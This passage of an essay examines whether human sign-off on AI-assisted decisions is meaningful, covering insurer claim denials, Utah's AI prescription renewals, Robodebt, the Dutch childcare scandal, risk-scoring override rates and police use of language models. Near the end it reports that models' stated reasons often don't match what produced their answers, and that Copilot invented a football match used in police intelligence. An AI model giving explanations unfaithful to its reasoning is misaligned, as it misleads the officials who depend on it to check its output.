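At that speed, the 300,000 refusals took physicians 100 hours in total. Thirty seconds on each would have taken 2,500 hours. The speed is an average, and one click could have covered many claims, so doctors may not have looked at each claim individually. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), patients suing Cigna in California allege that doctors refused payment in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files.

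Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' claims anyway. In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company says that PxDx sped up approvals. It also says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before refusing a claim, and that they would reverse a refusal on appeal if shown that the service was necessary. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes an earlier statement in which Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx.

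Cigna's list of what its directors reviewed doesn't mention the patient's medical records. Whether they needed the records depends on what they were asserting. Checking whether a policy covers a test for a particular diagnosis code takes seconds, and software can probably do it better than a physician can. Deciding whether the patient needed the test may require the records, because the doctor who ordered it may have entered an incomplete code or had a reason that no code captures. According to the plaintiffs, the refusals cited a lack of medical necessity, and Cigna had told its members that physicians would decide such questions.

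The court has dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. Cigna says the court found nothing in the plaintiffs' health plans that required payment or ruled out a system like PxDx. Two other claims survived: that Cigna breached its duty to members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and that it broke California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Both sides proposed that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

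### nH Predict and the staff before the signer

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, another large insurer, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, tells his story. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides federal health benefits for older Americans. His estate and other patients allege that the company let a tool called nH Predict make decisions that physicians should have made. The tool estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing the patient with about six million others.

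UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. All are physicians, and naviHealth trains them for eight to twelve weeks. The company says these directors review each patient's clinical information, apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

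Even if all of that is true, the prediction can still affect what the physician signs, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. If the tool predicts 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 17, the patient risks losing her coverage that day. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

That judgment may have been under pressure. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents showed a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. The target presumably applied to averages, so a coordinator could keep one patient longer but would then have to shorten other patients' stays. Even if a medical director studied every case honestly, concern for their jobs could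 have influenced which cases staff referred.

The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appealed against these refusals won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than 90%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if the figures are right, a physician who signed a wrong refusal would hardly ever hear about it, and one in twenty would be far too high an estimate of the missed errors that come back to the signer. Appeals are more common elsewhere. According to the newsletter, about 12% of refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment, were appealed across Medicare Advantage in 2023.

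In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. In the remaining dispute, the court will have to decide whether "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) also requires UnitedHealth to produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Stricter human reviewers at naviHealth could have caused some of that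 rise, so it doesn't show the tool's own effect.

UnitedHealth still denies wrongdoing. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, it says that it acted reasonably and in good faith, and that the court should not certify a class. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) scheduled arguments on class certification into spring 2027 and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. A *Minute Entry* (2026) from 1 September has since moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts.

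### What the new rules ask of the reviewer

Lawmakers have responded with rules on what the reviewing clinician must do. Would these rules stop a physician from approving forty refusals in ten minutes?

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. A physician who never opens the patient's file breaks this rule. One who spends fifteen seconds on it is harder to catch, because the law sets no minimum time. Regulators can inspect the software, but that won't tell them much about what the physician did with its output.

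An early version of Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have banned the use of AI to refuse a claim or prior authorisation on medical grounds. The medical director who made a refusal already had to sign it, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The legislature later replaced the proposed ban with requirements for the director, who since July 2026 must review each refusal individually, "exercise independent medical judgment" and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

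The director in a hurry would break the Arizona law if he relied on the draft alone. But "solely" causes the same problem here as in Article 22 of the GDPR, because he could also look at the diagnosis code and say he had relied on two things. "Independent medical judgment" is more demanding, and to apply it a court would need evidence of how he reached his decision. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the law as stopping insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That description understates the law, because an insurer could satisfy the description by having a physician click last, as the fast approver already does.

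Neither state's law would have helped Gene Lokken much. Arizona's covers commercial insurance, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans like his. Medicare's February 2024 guidance is closer to his case. It says an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end the patient's care based on that prediction alone.

Medicare has also started using AI in its own reviews. A pilot called WISeR began in six states in January 2026, in the part of Medicare that the government runs directly. This part has traditionally required little prior authorisation. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators, and earn a share of the spending they prevent. When Medicare announced the pilot, it promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final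 decision to refuse a request, and it required the companies to have clinicians with suitable expertise.

Of the three, that promise requires the least of the clinician. It specifies who decides but not how, so a qualified physician could satisfy its wording while approving each refusal in a second. The way the companies are paid also gives them a reason to prefer physicians who approve quickly, unless Medicare audits their refusals closely.

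### Prescriptions without a signer

Utah is testing whether some decisions need a clinician's signature. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

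Physicians were to review the system's output for the first 250 patients in Doctronic's Utah pilot, which was still in that phase when its first results came out in May. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though he added that the AI was doing all the work.

Once the physicians step back, no individual clinician will answer for a renewal. Doctronic will answer to the state under a contract. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that, in return, the state has agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company if it keeps to the contract's safety and privacy terms. A licensing board can stop a careless doctor from practicing, but the state's main threat against Doctronic is to withdraw that protection. The agreement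 covers the state's enforcement and wouldn't in itself stop a harmed patient from suing.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and a physician would disagree with about 65 of them. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, or the physician may have been wrong, and Utah has published no specialist check like the one at Northwell Health. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they might also have agreed too readily with a recommendation they had already seen. The sample was small, and the state has started an independent review.

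Much of the argument about the pilot is over whether renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes routine renewals as "administrative work" that slows clinics down. If that is right, the doctor's signature adds little beyond delay. But whoever reviews a renewal may notice that the patient's kidneys are failing or that another doctor has prescribed a drug that interacts with this one. Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the Office about the pilot in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of licensing complained that the launch had blindsided them.

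The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should have to see a patient's existing health record before renewing a prescription. It compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is sensible because a doctor who renews a drug without opening the record is no more likely than the software to notice a problem such as failing kidneys.

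### Is clinicians' review only symbolic?

In June 2026 *The Lancet* published a Viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues arguing that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, reproduces its summary. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinicians have too little time and freedom to question what the software produces. They add that a reviewer who sees one patient at a time can't detect harm to particular groups, and that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale no single doctor could. They think that relying on a clinician to be constantly available may even increase the risk in poorer countries with very large patient loads.

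The uses of AI above give this argument mixed support.

| Use | What the signer sees | Time spent | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe's note | The draft, alongside her own memory of the visit | 3 minutes 49 seconds a note with Nabla at UCLA | The note describes the visit |
| Cigna's PxDx refusal | Codes, coverage policy and basic claim information, by Cigna's account | 1.2 seconds on average, as reported; Cigna disputes this | The service was not medically necessary |
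| naviHealth refusal | The patient's clinical information, by UnitedHealth's account | UnitedHealth's memorandum gives no figure | The patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria |
| Utah renewal, first phase | The AI's interaction with the patient | The published summaries give no figure | The physician agrees with the renewal |
| Utah renewal, planned later phase | No clinician reviews each one | None | Nobody signs; Doctronic answers under its contract |

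"Symbolic" is a fair word for the PxDx sign-offs if the reported speed is roughly correct. It fits the doctor with a scribe much less well, at least while she still remembers the patient, and it doesn't fit Northwell's radiologists, who were usually right when they overruled the software. The point about groups is stronger, because even a careful medical director who reads every file wouldn't notice that a tool underestimates recovery times for, say, patients who live alone. To see that, someone has to compare outcomes across thousands of patients.

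Other critics are more hopeful that the present arrangements can be repaired. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who think a clinician's judgment can protect patients, provided the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and has a practical way to intervene. The new American laws mostly deal with authority, and none of them gives the reviewer more time.

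Abulibdeh and colleagues would instead move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools, and would let affected communities suspend harmful systems. The American Medical Association likewise wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ article, gives an example of why doctors object to being held liable. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid and sees a cyst she judges harmless, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient, and live with the consequences if the AI turns out to be right.

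## What does an official's signature stand for in public administration?

A benefits official who signs an AI-drafted refusal is using a power that a statute gave to a particular office. The person refused can therefore ask a court to cancel the decision because the wrong person made it, or because nobody considered her case, without showing that the answer was wrong. An insurer's customer mostly lacks this argument. Officials were signing other people's work long before software did any of it, and one of the leading American disputes about this practice was over the cost of selling cattle.

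### The one who decides must hear

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order that capped the fees market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law allowed this only after a "full hearing". The agencies sued, alleging that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that the order would be void if the allegation was true. It said that "the one who decides must hear" and compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's.

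The Court allowed an examiner to take the evidence and assistants to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered the evidence that justified his findings. It refused to treat the order's phrase "careful consideration of the entire record" as conclusive, because officials could then satisfy the statute by mere assertion. For the same reason, a click on an "approve" button labelled "I have reviewed this file" should not be treated as conclusive evidence that the official reviewed it.

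The case went back for trial, and the Secretary testified. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of exhibits. Staff had written 180 findings, which he signed after changing a few of the rates. He had dipped into the record, read the agencies' briefs and the oral argument at home, and discussed the findings with his officials. He called the order his "own independent reactions" to their work. In its second *Morgan v. United States* ruling, in 1938, the US Supreme Court was willing to assume that he had understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to see the government's claims and answer them.

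The dispute returned over a new order in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). This time the trial court had let the agencies question the Secretary at length about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials. The Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned this way, any more than a judge should be.

So the official has to exercise judgment, but the person affected usually can't ask him whether he did. The Court later allowed two exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which said that courts may question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith, or if the agency made no formal findings that a court could examine instead. The second exception will seldom apply to an agency whose software writes findings for every file.

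The Morgan cases are a limited guide to AI-assisted decisions. The 1936 ruling concerned a decision that required a hearing, which the Court distinguished from ordinary administration, so a routine benefits letter may carry a lighter duty. The judges also had no software logs to consider. A log showing that an official approved 200 files in an hour would be strong evidence that he hadn't read them, without anyone having to question him about his thinking. But American courts restrict what the parties can add to the agency's record, so a claimant might struggle to get the log in front of a judge.

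### Delegation, and a letter that decided nothing

No minister can personally consider every file in a large department. The law deals with this partly through delegation, where the office-holder gives someone else the power to decide. In Britain, under a principle from the 1943 case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a civil servant can usually decide in a minister's name without any formal transfer of power.

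The Supreme Court said in 1936 that Morgan would have been a simple case of delegation if the Assistant Secretary, who heard the argument, had also made the findings and the order. The problem was that someone else took responsibility for the result. An AI-assisted decision can be split the same way, with software processing the file and an official taking responsibility. Delegation solves this only if the law lets officials delegate to software. Some laws do, such as Australia's Business Names Registration Act, which treats certain computer decisions as the agency's own. Where no such law exists, the agency has to maintain that the official decided and the software only helped.

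In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the official handling a taxpayer's request didn't decide it either. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. The request went to an officer in Hobart who had the legal authority to grant it but thought he didn't. After speaking to Pintarich and his accountant, the officer keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter under a Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January and described this "payout figure" as including interest.

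The officer did not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to let Pintarich pay the tax while the office considered the interest, and he couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Accountants Daily reported that the system did not let the officer customise the text. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that he still owed most of the interest.

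All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the tax office to honour. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters, but they thought such cases would be rare.

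Justice Kerr dissented. In his view an official can make a decision that differs from the one he intended, just as a court order binds the parties even if it contains a slip. An officer with authority over this request had deliberately sent a letter that looked to everyone like the decision on it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He thought that letting an agency disown such a letter because of what its officer had been thinking would undermine administrative law. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and he said the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

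The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018), so the majority's test stood. Academic lawyers have criticised the test. *Deliberation and automation*, an article on the case, argues for a flexible and modern reading of "decision".

Kerr has the better argument where a person has relied on a favourable letter. The agency chose the template and employed the officer, and only the agency could have checked the text. The majority's test might help someone who receives an unfavourable letter, since she could argue that a refusal nobody thought about has no legal effect. But it might also leave her with nothing to appeal against, because the Australian statute that Pintarich used lets people challenge decisions, and such a refusal might not count as one. The majority said their test may not apply to every legal question, so later courts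 could avoid that result.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that demanded repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran until 2019. The scheme calculated debts with simple arithmetic, without AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government removing officials from a decision.

A person's benefit depended on her earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' reports of her pay that often covered a whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system compared these reports with the earnings she had declared and prompted her to explain any difference online. If she didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the period the employer had given. Any fortnight in which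 the average exceeded her allowance then counted as an overpayment.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her employer reported A$13,000 for the year. The system would spread this over 26 fortnights, at A$500 each, and count A$6,500 as undeclared income from her time on benefits. It would bill her for the supposed overpayment and usually add a 10% penalty.

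The department had matched data with the tax office for years, but until then a mismatch had only prompted a person to look at the file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. It left the compliance team's phone number off them so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to direct callers back to the website. Recipients had to show what they had earned as much as five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

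The pilots had already shown that only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts and notifying people of them.

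No official considered these debts individually before they went out, so no one signed for them as a medical director would. The scheme was unlawful because it used averaged income where the law required actual fortnightly income. The lack of individual review did not in itself make it unlawful, because Australian social security law allowed the department to use computer programs to make decisions. Still, a compliance officer who rang the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the automation, by "removing the human element", was a key factor in the scheme's harm.

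On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later Prime Minister, signed a minute approving further work on the proposal. The minute included a correct warning that the scheme would need new legislation, and by signing he agreed that the two departments involved should work on the legislation. Less than a fortnight later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed, and it avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging. A Cabinet committee gave the proposal final approval on 25 March, but its ministers never saw the warning.

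The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask the obvious question of why the need for legislation had disappeared. He rejected the finding. The Commission also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services.

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared four of them, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager in Campbell's department, had intentionally misled officials in the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded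 that it was lawful. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence. They had made some of their key admissions to the commission itself, and a criminal court could not have used those admissions.

Most of the payment came from public funds. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and in 2020 it reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct, but he could not discipline Campbell because she had already left the service. The people found to have done wrong had mostly hidden or ignored legal problems, which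 an official checking individual debts might never have known about. Restoring the checks would have prevented many of the false debts but would not have kept officials from misleading Cabinet.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the official received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The model used whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor in the score, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled this unlawful and discriminatory.

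An official in that position doesn't know the reason for the score, so she can't check it. She can only search the file for problems, and many families' paperwork has some, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract or no proof that they paid a small parental contribution. Because the score has already made her suspicious, she could easily mistake an ordinary muddle for fraud.

The consequences were severe because the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance when parents couldn't account for part of their childcare costs. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove a payment of €300 might have to return all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing application of the law until October 2019. Many families ended up tens of thousands of euros in debt, and some lost their homes.

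The model was only one of the ways families got into this trouble. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Without the model, some families would have escaped attention, but those groups would still have suffered, as would anyone else penalised under the all-or-nothing rule.

A Dutch official was therefore responsible for many of these decisions in a way that no Australian official was for a Robodebt letter. This helped the parents little. The official had formal authority and could open the file, but she did not know the reason for the suspicion, and the rule she applied left little room for leniency. She could also have sincerely believed that she had checked the case properly.

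Again, most of those who answered for it ranked well above her. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the next month. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, so the money went from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each of them at least €30,000. As with Robodebt, someone inside the organisation had raised the alarm. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the advice, though she later became the junior minister responsible for compensation.

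### How often officials overrule the score

An agency may cite its officials' power to overrule the system as evidence that they are in charge. A natural response is to ask how often they use it.

From 2014, Poland used a computerised interview with 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could get, and those in the third could get very little. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures that the digital rights group Panoptykon publicised. AlgorithmWatch said this was partly because staff lacked time, feared their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on profiling data belonged in a statute.

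In Catalonia, prison staff use the RisCanvi tool to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The estimate can affect whether an inmate gets leave or parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool's result in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases.

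These rates alone don't show whether officials are using their judgment. Northwell's radiologists overruled their software in only about 2% of scans, but when they did, specialists usually agreed with them. The official figures may also miss some disagreement. A Polish clerk who wanted a different profile could get one by rewording a question or entering a different answer, and nobody would record that as an override. VioGén let officers raise a woman's risk level but not lower it, so an officer who thought a score was too high had to accept it.

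The override rate becomes more useful when we also have an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. Let *r* be the override rate, with *e* the tool's error rate and *d* the detection rate, as before. Every correction is an override, so the corrections can't outnumber the overrides. In symbols, *e* × *d* ≤ *r*, which means that

*d* ≤ *r* ÷ *e*

The table shows the highest share of errors that officials could have corrected, assuming every override was right. An "error" is a score that a careful, well-informed assessor would have changed. Nobody knows the tools' true error rates, so the table gives this share for three assumed rates.

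| Tool | Override rate | If 5% of scores are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | 0.58% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| RisCanvi | 3.2% | 64% | 32% | 16% |
| VioGén | About 5% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The Polish figure is hard to defend. Unless well over 95% of the interview's results were right, which is a lot to expect from 24 questions, staff officially corrected almost none of its errors. The Spanish figures could reflect careful review, but only if the tools are very accurate.

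Outcomes can also mislead about how well officers used their judgment. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a Spanish judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had scored 55 of the women as being at low or negligible risk. An officer who talked to some of them at length might have seen the danger. But most women in the system get low scores, so many of the deaths would fall in that group even with a good tool. Judging the officers would require knowing what was in each file when they accepted the score, and how often they had looked beyond the score.

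### Police work that a language model drafts

Scoring tools like RisCanvi and VioGen give an official a number or a level. General-purpose models write the analysis itself, and *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that this undermines human review in policing. With a narrow tool, such as a face-matching system, the officer and the software do different jobs. The software reports a possible match, with an error rate that researchers can measure, and the officer considers it alongside information the software doesn't have, for instance that the suspect was in hospital that day.

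A language model that summarises a case file does part of a police officer's own job. The officer can notice that the summary leaves out an earlier threat only by already knowing the file or by reading it, and in either case the summary is of little use. Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can't have both the full time savings and full human judgment over the same work.

They also point to research showing that the reasons a model gives often don't match what produced its answer. The Dutch officials got a score with no explanation, while a police officer using a language model gets a fluent explanation that may have little to do with the result. That could be worse, because it gives her less reason to look for the real explanation.

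The argument is strongest for omissions, where checking can mean doing the work again, but it goes too far as a general rule. Checking is often much quicker than writing, as when a summary links each sentence to the witness statement behind it. Sometimes the officer also has independent knowledge of the facts. American police forces use software that drafts incident reports from body-camera recordings, and the officer who signs the report was there, like a doctor checking a scribe's note. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the officer to sign such a report to verify its facts, and requires the force to keep the first AI draft. A defence lawyer can then compare the two and see what the officer changed. Even so, the signed report is weaker evidence of what the officer remembers than one she wrote unaided, because the draft may have shaped her memory.

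Many frameworks call for closer human review only when the stakes are high. Relins and Birks object that it is hard to tell in advance which uses are high-stakes. Using a model to summarize an incident may look like a clerical convenience, but a supervisor may later rely on the summary when deciding whether a child is in danger, and she may not know that a model wrote it.

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police gave officials in Birmingham intelligence about supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The officials then barred the supporters from a match against Aston Villa. The intelligence mentioned an earlier game against West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that AI was not the source, apparently because he didn't know that it was. In January 2026 he corrected this and said that the mistake had come from Microsoft's Copilot. He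 retired days later, after the home secretary said that she had lost confidence in him. The invented match was one of several failings in the force's evidence, so the AI error alone doesn't explain his departure.

Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer narrow tools where they can, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. Their case is mostly conceptual, and they don't measure how many errors officers miss. A pause would also leave officers doing paperwork that the models could help with. It seems reasonable for summaries that feed into decisions about safety or liberty, where an omission can do great harm and the reader is unlikely to notice it, but it's harder to justify for something like a draft press release.

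### Who has to be accountable under government-wide rules

Governments have started to write rules on AI that apply to all their agencies. Most of these rules make someone answerable for the AI system as a whole, but they differ on whether an official must also make each decision.

Canada has the clearest rule on individual decisions. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. An agency must complete a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels of impact. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is normally responsible for the assessment and for making sure that people get a meaningful explanation.

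The directive sensibly requires a person to make the final decision where the stakes are highest, and it gives each system a senior owner. But it can't ensure that this person does more than the Dutch officials did. Unless a department also takes the duty to explain seriously, it could meet the requirement with an official who sees a recommendation without the reasons for it.

The main US federal rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice used a similar test for credit scores, based on how much the decision depends on the output. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their effects, training the staff who operate them, and providing human oversight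 and accountability. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing. The memorandum largely leaves agencies to decide what oversight is adequate, so two agencies could expect very different things of officials who use similar software.

Australia is still developing its rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government would consider both the framework and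 the audit body, without promising to create either.

Some reforms have followed. Since December 2025, a government policy has required agencies to name an accountable owner for each significant use of AI. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also notes that the government has tightened its budget process and the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman, changes that directly address the misconduct the Commission found.

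None of this guarantees that an official can change a wrong result. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes how the government now sets support packages for older people. A human assessor meets the person and enters the details, and a program calculates the package. The assessor cannot override the result, even if she has spent an hour in the person's home and is certain it is wrong. The official who owns the system has probably never met the person.

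## Who should answer when a signed decision is wrong?

The patient who broke her other hip after the insurer ended her cover can blame the medical director, the insurer or the supplier, and each of them can blame another. The medical director relied on a system his employer chose. The insurer had a physician approve the letter. The supplier only sold a prediction, and its contract probably left the decision to the insurer's doctors. Some philosophers think nobody may deserve the blame in cases like hers, while others worry that the person who signed will get all of it.

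### Does anybody qualify?

On most accounts, people are to blame for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have known the risk. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that learns can cause harm for which nobody meets these conditions, which he called a responsibility gap. The engineers don't write the rules that such a machine follows, and neither they nor its operators can always predict what it will do. Walton (2026) explains in *The Decision No One Authored* that, on this argument, the harm may come from training data that nobody fully inspected and a pattern of reliance that nobody designed.

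The refusal letter is a poor example of such a gap. The supplier could have predicted that the system would overlook some notes, and could have tested how often, even if no engineer could have predicted that it would overlook this nurse's note. The insurer could have predicted that a physician with fifteen seconds wouldn't find the missed notes. We blame a haulage company that lets its drivers go without sleep, even though it can't tell which of them will crash. Matthias's argument works better for a kind of failure that nobody had reason to look for. Walton notes that the philosophers Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs doubt, on different grounds, that anyone has established a real gap.

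Responsibility for a decision can be difficult to assign even when no machine is involved. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. At the insurer, one person left the nursing notes out of the data feed, another bought the software and a third set the pace of the queue. Each played a small part and could argue that the letter would have gone out anyway.

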